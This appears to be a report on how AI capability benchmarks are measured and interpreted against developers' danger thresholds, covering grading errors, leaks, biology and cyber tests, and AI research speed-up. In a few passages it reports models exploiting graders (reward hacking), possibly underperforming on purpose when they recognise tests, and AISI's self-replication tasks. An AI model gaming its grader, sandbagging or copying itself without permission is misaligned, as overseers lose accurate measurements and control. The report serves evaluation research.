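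Technical failures can hide successes in the same way. When Epoch AI tested the model Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of its 48 attempts, and the program generally marked these as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. One more success among those eight would have doubled its score, and might have been on the hardest problem it solved. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the limit on the text a model could produce per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching the limit.

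Faulty answer keys can change the order of models as well as their scores. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites an audit of a test in which AI systems turn questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and reference queries changed the systems' ranking.

### Leaked answers and exploited graders

A model may also have seen the answer before the test or found it during it. Suppose four randomly chosen problems from the 200-problem test have leaked, and the model now solves all four. The chance that at least one of them is among the 50 it could not otherwise solve is 69%. Average accuracy rises by only 1.25 points, because the model would have solved some of the four anyway.

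Repeating the test exposes many lucky guesses but not leaked answers. A model that has memorized an answer will usually give it every time, so the false success looks like a reliable ability.

Access to the web makes the problem worse. In its April 2025 clean-up, Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, checked each by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This was reasonable for a test of what models know, but would be wrong for a test of what someone could do with a model, since a real user can also search.

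By 2026, testers were checking whether AI agents looked up solutions during a test. In FrontierCode 2.0, an agent makes a change to a real open-source project, and the finished change may already be online. A program scans the record of each attempt, and Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero if the scan shows that the agent looked up the solution. The firm also deleted 600 published questions from its own knowledge test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave tests with private questions more weight in its overall index to prevent developers from gaming the index.

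Some models exploit the grader, for example by changing its code or by writing code that passes its tests without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and its reviewers then correct the scores.

This effort matters most for the longest tasks, because a model gains little by cheating on tasks it can complete honestly. Suppose ten runs in METR's suite of 228 tasks succeeded through undetected cheating. With six runs per task, they would raise the overall success rate by less than one percentage point. If all ten were on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, they would raise the success rate on those tasks by more than five points, and that is where the data on the strongest models are thinnest.

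### Picking the best result

Even when every answer is graded correctly, the highest of several scores tends to be above the true success rate. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19% on Tier 4, with a standard error of about 6 points. If ten models all had a true success rate of 19% and their results were independent, the highest score would average about 28%. On a new set of equally difficult problems, the model with that score would average 19%.

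Real models attempt the same problems and tend to solve the same ones, so their results are not independent and the inflation is smaller. It is still largest on small sets of very hard problems, where scores are least precise.

A developer also chooses test conditions such as the tools, the computing power and the set of problems. OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for its o3 and o3-mini models differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed the models more computing, or tested on a different subset, with 180 problems instead of 290. All of these choices are legitimate, but a reader who compares the highest published score for each model is comparing the test conditions as well as the models.

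The next table shows how each error affects the 200-problem test described above. Without errors, the model solves 75 problems on average (37.5%), and the hardest of these is typically about 2.8 units above its ability.

| Change to the test | Average accuracy | Difficulty threshold | Hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 more problems, three units above the model's ability | −2.3 points | no systematic change | chance of reaching that level rises from 40% to 71% |
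| 2% false passes on the 50 problems out of reach | +0.5 points | +0.05 units | 64% chance of a false record |
| 5% of all keys faulty, so right answers fail | −1.9 points | −0.2 units | 5% chance that the true record is lost |
| Four leaked problems, chosen at random | +1.25 points | +0.13 units | 69% chance of a false record |
| Best of 20 runs | +4.1 points | +0.4 units | rises to about 3.7 units above ability |

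False successes distort the maximum, the difficulty of the hardest problem solved, more than they distort average accuracy or the threshold. Errors that hide real successes distort it least, because losing a success changes the maximum only if that success was the hardest. Both kinds of error shift average accuracy and the threshold, usually in proportion to the number of wrongly marked answers. These thresholds come from a Rasch model with known difficulties, and they could move more if the slope were also fitted.

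### Repeated runs and a required success rate

The simplest protection against luck is to run the model several times and require more than one success. Suppose the tester makes eight attempts at each of the 50 problems beyond the model's ability, with an independent 2% chance of a false pass on each attempt. A false record is almost certain if one success is enough to count a problem as solved, but requiring three successes in eight lowers the chance to about 2%.

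The rule also hides rare but real abilities. Model B in the first example had a 20% chance of solving problem 9 on each attempt, so it would get at least three successes in eight attempts only about 20% of the time. Where one success could do serious harm, a tester should also report isolated successes and label them as unconfirmed.

A required success rate is just as informative on easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts were grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one attempt, and solved every family at least once in four attempts. When they had to succeed on every attempt in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and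 succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Repeated runs do not make up for a shortage of problems. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 40 hard CritPt problems five times. If a model had a 50% chance of solving every problem, the standard error of its average would be 3.5 points. If it always solved half of the problems and never solved the others, all five runs would give the same results, and repeating them would not reduce the 7.9-point standard error in estimating its average on other problems of the same kind. Real models fall between these extremes. When runs of the same problem mostly give the same result, a tester learns more from a new problem than from another run.

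Adding hard problems to a test makes the estimates of the threshold and of the success rate at each difficulty level more precise. It also raises the expected difficulty of the hardest problem solved, so a tester should not compare records from before and after the addition.

### Reading the transcripts

Wrong answer keys, leaks and exploited graders can produce the same false passes on every run, so a tester has to read the model's work to find them. The tester may find in the transcript that the model guessed, recalled a published solution or altered the marking program. On the 200-problem test, a reviewer could check the ten hardest successes instead of all 75 and still catch most false records for the hardest problem solved.

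Checking only the successes would bias the result downwards, because it would remove false passes but leave correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the key. Reviewers should also check some of the failures. A good place to start is with problems on which several models confidently give the same answer and the key has a different one, since *HLE-Verified* found that errors were common where models were confident.

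Test makers can also choose problems that need no answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. No answers could leak before the benchmark came out because none existed, Lean rejects invalid proofs, and the common budget stops one company from making more attempts than others. Someone could make a mistake when translating a problem into Lean, so after a surprising success, a person would need to check that the model had solved the problem Erdős posed.

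### Intervals that resample the problems

A confidence interval should account for the choice of problems as well as the randomness of the model's answers. METR's intervals are wide partly because they account for both. METR uses the bootstrap, a method that here involves resampling the tasks. In the simplest form of the bootstrap, each resampled set is as large as the original but repeats some tasks and omits others.

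Resampling works well for average accuracy and usually for a threshold, but badly for a maximum. Model B's hardest solved problem was number 9 out of ten. About 35% of the resampled sets leave out problem 9, and B's record then falls to 5 or lower. In the other 65%, the record stays at 9. No resample can give 10, even if B would have solved problem 10 on its next attempt. The interval shows that B's record depends on one problem, but not how much harder a problem B might solve.

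Resampling also reproduces any errors in the original data. If a third of the answer keys are faulty, about a third in each resampled set will be too, and the interval can be narrow but wrong. The margins of error Epoch AI published for FrontierMath in 2025 reflected the number of problems but not the errors in them, and Epoch later corrected or removed 147 problems.

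## What a danger threshold asks a test to measure

If a test of dangerous abilities misses a real success, the developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. That can be worse than a false record on a mathematics test, which may embarrass the company. Developers set out their danger thresholds in published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. The thresholds differ in wording, and the wording determines what a test has to measure.

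The company policies that matter most here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) covers much the same risks. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

None of these documents sets a pass mark on a particular benchmark. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, reasoning that fixed tests can miss new risks or give warnings too early. Under the EU code, companies define their own risk levels, which must be measurable and based on what models can do.

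### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold applies to models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and must have safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High, according to The Decoder. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The EU code refers to significantly lowering barriers to entry.

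All four describe help, so a test needs to measure how much more people can do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. If 10% of volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task without the model and 25% complete it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Neither the model's average accuracy on biology questions nor the hardest question it has answered measures uplift, because a model that answers expert questions may add little if beginners mostly fail at practical laboratory work. Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, which no test of a model can supply.

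Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It applies if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A test for this threshold should measure how hard a problem the model can solve. The model's failures on easy problems matter little, because the team includes people with recent doctorates who can solve those themselves.

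Part of OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Such a model would have to be reliable at many steps in a row, including the easy ones.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the obstacles to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The first is to develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the program's makers. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when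 given only a general goal.

One exploit against one system would set a record but would not meet the first definition, which requires many systems. A tester would need to measure the share of a set of hard targets that the model can break into at least once, which is pass@k on hard problems only. The second definition doesn't include the word "many", so one complete attack in a realistic test environment could be enough if the reviewers agreed that the strategy was new.

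For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind again refers to expected harm at severe scale, from high-impact attacks. The EU code refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a high score on a hacking test does not by itself cross any of its thresholds.

### Automated AI research

For AI research, the companies use two kinds of definition: replacing human researchers and speeding up progress.

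Google DeepMind's automation level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's version is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The model's weakest skill matters most here, because the company still needs people for any kind of work the model can't do. Neither a record on a hard research problem nor a high average would show that a model meets these definitions. Testers would need to sample the whole range of the work, measure the share of tasks on which the model is reliable enough, as Cover@τ does, and find out how much the model costs to run.

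The other kind of definition concerns the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes a sustained period in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of improvement in overall AI capabilities, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling is relative to the fastest rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

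In Anthropic's example, if a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the scale of training, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that a company would need to make its researchers about ten times as fast to keep progress at double the old rate.

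An average measure is the right one for this definition because analysts need a score that rises steadily enough to have a slope before they can say that progress has doubled. A record that stays flat for months and then jumps is a poor basis for calculating that slope. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The threshold has been hard to apply. Anthropic has reworded it twice since February 2026. In April, it clarified that the threshold refers to the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Estimates of the speed-up are also too uncertain to settle a close case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in a private Anthropic document implied a speed-up of 1.97, just below the required factor of two.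 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about two, with a range from about 1.3 to 3.

The policy also says "observe or expect", so a company can cross the threshold through a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so. On November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the announcement was about a trend and the document was about a single model.

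The EU code lists automating AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for risks, but doesn't give it a separate category.

### When a rare success is enough

The right measure also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. If attempts are cheap and independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

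1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

An average score of 2% would look harmless, but for this threat the attacker is likely to succeed.

Now suppose that each failure has a 5% chance of ending the effort, perhaps because defenders notice it or the attacker runs out of materials. On each attempt, the model succeeds with probability p, or fails in a way that ends everything with probability (1 − p) × 5%. Otherwise the attacker tries again under the same conditions. The chance that success comes first is

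p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.05)

For the same model, this is 0.02 / 0.069, or about 29%.

| Success probability per attempt | 100 attempts, failure costs nothing | Each failure has a 5% chance of ending the effort | Only one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 29% | 2% |
| 10% | 99.997% | 69% | 10% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 95% | 50% |

If an attacker can fail without consequence, raising a model's success rate from 2% to 10% changes little, because the attacker was already likely to succeed eventually. A tester should therefore look for rare successes. If a failure can end the effort, the same improvement more than doubles the danger, so the tester should measure the success probability more carefully.

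The same skill can fall under both cases. Someone looking for flaws in a program can often practise on a private copy, where a failed attempt alerts nobody. An attack on a live system is more like the second case. In biology, attempts are slow and expensive, and a novice may not be able to tell whether one has worked. An AI company that automates its own research can survive many failed experiments, but each one uses computing power and time.

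These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task usually all succeeded or all failed. In the extreme case, a model with an average success rate of 2% might always succeed against one target in 50 and never against the rest. An attacker who wants one particular target would then gain nothing by repeating the attempt. An attacker who would accept any target could try 100 different ones and still have an 87% chance of at least one success. So testers should report which targets the model succeeded against and how often.

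### When every step must work

Many harmful projects have several stages, and a failure at any of them can ruin the whole. If a project has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance at each, its chance of completing all ten is

0.9^10 = 35%

Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step has about a 35% chance of finishing the project, while a model with a 99% chance per step has about a 90% chance. A test of single steps would show a gap of only nine percentage points between these models, though the second is more than twice as likely to finish the project.

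The ability to recover from mistakes matters as much. If the 90% model can recognise a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99%, matching the better model's. A test that stops at the first error would not measure this ability.

An average over the steps can also hide the step most likely to stop the model. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 20% chance of completing the tenth. Its average is 91%, but its chance of completing all ten alone is only 18%. If the user is an expert who can always do the tenth step without help, their combined chance is 91%. The model's danger therefore depends on what its users can already do, which is why the policies specify whether they mean a novice, a well-funded team or a model working alone.

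### Showing that an ability is present or absent

One success can show that a model has an ability, provided that reviewers have read the transcript and ruled out a leak or a faulty grader. That is enough for a threshold that describes a single hard task, but not for one that requires many successes or a measured amount of help.

Showing that an ability is absent takes much more testing than showing that it is present. Suppose that an attacker can make 100 independent attempts at a task, and a developer wants to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 10%. The model's success probability per attempt must then be below about 0.1%. To show this, the developer needs about 2,800 attempts without a success, or 28 times as many as the attacker. This covers only one task, and an attacker may have several to choose from.

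The test must also be hard enough. Developers often test a model on a task that is easier than the real threat, since a model that can't do the easier task presumably can't carry out the threat either. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer use that task to rule out the threat, but the pass doesn't prove that the model could carry it out. The developer then needs harder tasks, closer to the threat itself, which are slower and riskier to test.

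Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Its case rested partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

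In August, OpenAI reached the same point in cybersecurity. It said early test results for its Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out the model meeting the Critical definition. Because of that possibility, it tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. OpenAI had taken a similar approach to the High level in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

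A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger reduces the harm from abilities its tests miss. But it will also sometimes restrict a harmless model, and it will do so more often if its tests are too easy.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may also fail a test because the testers did not bring out its full ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. A better prompt, a useful tool or more time to reason can let the model pass, and someone else may find such an improvement after the model's release.

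More attempts don't solve the problem of a tester having a worse set-up than an attacker. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt with the tester's set-up and a 2% chance with the attacker's. In 100 attempts, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success.

In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Its policy now required its tests to match the effort it expected from possible attackers. Under the EU code, testers should likewise match the skill of people who might misuse the model.

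Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its testers do, so its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to speed up that research with Google's models. The company can therefore also use its own rate of progress as evidence.

A model may also score low on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly on every attempt, giving it more attempts would not help.

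Because of these uncertainties, developers try to act before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it if a model could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The alert level has to be lower when models are improving faster or assessments are further apart. Anthropic's first policy required a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 after finding that it could not measure such a margin with confidence.

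### The case for averages

To know how close a model is to a danger threshold, a developer needs a measure that changes gradually, which is one of the best arguments for averages. A model's best result on a dangerous task may stay at zero until it first succeeds, while its average score on related, easier tasks may rise for months beforehand.

Averages are also less sensitive than records to extra attempts and faulty items. The version of the Epoch Capabilities Index Anthropic uses covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so an error in one benchmark should barely change the trend. Because the index puts old and new models on one scale, analysts can check whether progress has sped up by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores, then comparing their slopes.

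The main objection to using an average score is that it can hide a single dangerous skill. Suppose that 20 questions on a 1,000-question test require such a skill, and a new model's success rate on them rises from 5% to 95%. That adds 1.8 percentage points to the overall score. If the model's success rate on the other 980 questions falls by two percentage points, its average falls slightly, and anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing important had changed.

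A separate average for the 20 questions would reveal the change, but only if the testers knew in advance which skill to watch. Even then, if the threshold describes one hard task and only one of the questions is that hard, solving it adds five percentage points to the separate average, the same as solving any of the 19 routine ones. The developer therefore has to look at the hard question on its own.

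## Which measure has given better warning of dangerous capability

A developer can track both an average score and a few hard tasks, but it has to decide which should trigger stronger safeguards. Since 2023, testers have used both kinds of measure on skills relevant to danger thresholds, and their results show which kind changed first.

### Lead time and false alarms

To compare the two measures fairly as warning signs, researchers would have to decide in advance which event counts as crossing a danger threshold and what result on each measure counts as an alarm. They could then count the months between each alarm and the crossing (the lead time), as well as the false alarms, meaning those not followed by a crossing within, say, two years. They would need both numbers because setting the alarm lower can lengthen the lead time but also produces more false alarms.

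Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold when it has a 50% chance of completing a particular dangerous task, and new models gain one unit of ability on the Rasch scale every three months. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts with each new model has an even chance of seeing at least one success once the success probability reaches 0.7%, about 15 months before the crossing. With ten attempts per model, the lead time is eight months. A tester who tracks the average score on tasks three units easier will see it pass 50% nine months before the crossing.

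Grading errors can set off an alarm that relies on a single success. If a flawed grader passes 0.5% of failed attempts, a model with no ability at all has a 39% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts. Such errors hardly change the average score on easier tasks, but to use that average as an alarm, the tester has to know how much harder the dangerous task is. If the gap is one unit instead of three, the warning comes only three months ahead. If it is ten units, the alarm comes two and a half years early.

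There is much less real evidence than this test requires. Each developer crosses a given threshold only once, and nobody set the alarm levels beforehand. The cases from 2023 to 2026 can therefore show which measure moved first, but not how often each would raise a false alarm.

### Biology: the question scores moved first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Its simplest biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on it, and models overtook them at the beginning of 2024.

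Models then gained harder and more practical abilities. In mid-2024 a model first gave better advice than experts on experiments that had gone wrong. In late 2024 models began to write feasible instructions for laboratory procedures, and AISI later confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. By mid-2025 models were also better than experts at giving advice based on photographs of an experiment, but they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

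An average score on questions gave the earliest warning, most of a year before the first feasible instructions. But it was not evidence that a model could help a beginner, which is what the developers' thresholds for biology describe. AISI measured that separately and found that non-experts who used a model to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have.

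### Cybench: from 11 minutes to the ceiling

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first public cybersecurity tests to report the difficulty of the hardest task each model solved. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level hacking competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. They also reported the share of tasks each model solved.

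Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks without help, GPT-4o 12.5%, and o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus 10% each. The hardest task each model solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes. Only the average score showed a difference between the models, but the hardest task solved showed much more clearly how far they were from the hardest tasks in the set, which had taken people more than a hundred times as long.

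That distance did not last. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved 35.9% of the tasks with ten attempts at each, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% seven months later. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported about 100% with 30 attempts. Because the number of attempts differs, these figures do not form a proper trend with the single-attempt results from 2024. But the test had reached its ceiling, so neither its average nor its record could give any further warning.

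Models are now reaching the top score on harder tests too. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. In a British and American government evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored only 42.4% on a similar test, ExploitGym. A developer that relied on ExploitBench alone could not tell Astra from a far stronger successor.

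### AISI's hacking tests, by level and by length

AISI sorts its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. A "technical non-expert" task requires some technical background, an apprentice task one to three years in cybersecurity, a practitioner task three to ten years, and an expert task more than ten. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates an expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

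| Date | Apprentice tasks | Expert tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | under 9% | no successes | |
| 2025 | 50% | first successes, from April | |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | close to the level of Mythos Preview | | 16 steps on average, no complete run |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | over 85% | 73% | 22 steps on average, 3 complete runs in 10 |
| May 2026 (newer Mythos Preview) | | | 6 complete runs in 10 |

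The average score on apprentice tasks gave the earlier warning in 2024 and early 2025, because it was rising before any model could do an expert task. By 2026 the average no longer distinguished between the leading models. Mythos Preview stood out on the long attack, but its accuracy on isolated tasks was, according to UC Today, broadly comparable to that of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The first expert successes were also a good warning. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. An overall average would have made this look minor, because only eight of the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level. If a model went from zero to 73% on those eight and stayed the same on the rest, its average would rise by about eight points.

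Some of the rise may come from better testing. In April 2026 AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per task, whereas a 2025 experiment used 2.5 million. In that experiment, two weeks of work on the prompts and tools around one model raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with 13% of the tokens the basic one needed. A first success therefore depends on the tester's effort as well as the model, and more effort in 2024 might have produced the warning earlier.

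Averages gave a short warning of the complete attacks, but only because AISI counted the steps models completed. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results of the April test. Before that test, no model had finished The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, had completed half the steps on average.

Most of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 in average steps, 22 compared with 16, came from its three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. A tester who published only the averages would have left out the complete runs, which were the most important result.

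In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, so that was a clear advance. The rise from three runs to six on The Last Ones is weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time if both versions were equally good.

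The trend in task length gave warning that models would complete longer hacking tasks, but not of how soon. AISI used METR's method to estimate the length of hacking task that models could complete half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months, which AISI treated as an upper bound on the doubling time. Going from one hour to 20 takes 4.3 doublings, so at that pace models would have reached 20-hour tasks in the spring of 2028, or in the autumn of 2027 if they started from two hours. Mythos Preview finished a 20-hour attack in the spring of 2026.

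A result on one simulation is not equivalent to a time horizon, and AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the gap of more than a year is large enough to matter to anyone who planned safeguards around the trend. AISI's range results from 2025 had also suggested there was more time. On one range with nine "flags", models could increasingly find the easiest of the first three, but seldom the second or third.

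By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its Astra model met the company's Critical definition in cybersecurity. That was 16 months after the first success on an expert task and four months after the first complete run of The Last Ones. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra met the definition, and Astra is a different company's model from those in the earlier results. Still, a government that had treated the first expert-task success as a warning would have had more than a year to prepare.

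Partial success on long attacks can also mislead. AISI tests whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission, which requires every stage in a sequence to work. On 11 such tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The best models were strongest at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at installing a copy and keeping access to it. The average success rate was a useful early sign that the skill was growing, but it overstated how close the models were to completing the whole sequence.

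### Open-weight models: general scores and hacking skills diverge

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which is how long defenders have to prepare. Estimates of that time depend on the measure used.

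Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

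The gap looks about twice as long for cybersecurity alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from hacking benchmarks. The leading open-weight model on that index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Barry and Raschka compared different models on different dates and indexes, so their figures alone cannot show that open-weight models are weaker at hacking than at other work.

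AISI's results allow a closer comparison because they include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind on Raschka's general measure when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, a gap of four to five months. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Someone who relied on the general measure would have expected Kimi to be more dangerous than it was, which is the safer mistake for a defender.

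The type of hacking test matters too. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with closed ones. At all four difficulty levels of the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On the long ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Sorting the short tasks by difficulty did not reveal this weakness, because it appeared only when the model had to keep an attack going over many steps. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan.

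A developer can also change a dangerous skill on purpose. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The share of tasks it failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Readers could not have worked this out from a general index, because it combines many other skills.

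The filtered model still scored far above its predecessor, which scored 33%. The new average does not show which tasks the model can no longer do. The filtering did more for safety than the 9.5-point drop suggests if those tasks were the hardest attacks, and less if they were routine ones that an attacker can do without help.

A model that lags on an index can already be dangerous. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Barry placed this same model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. That lag accurately measured its relative position, but only a test on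 a real target showed what an attacker could do with it.

### The speed of AI research at Anthropic

For AI research, the main public evidence was an average, partly because no harder tests were left. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company became less confident in that judgment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer captured all the gains of newer models.

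METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside the company, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

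Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the interval did not show whether the company had reached it. The estimate also depended heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the all-developer figure may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because the company's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

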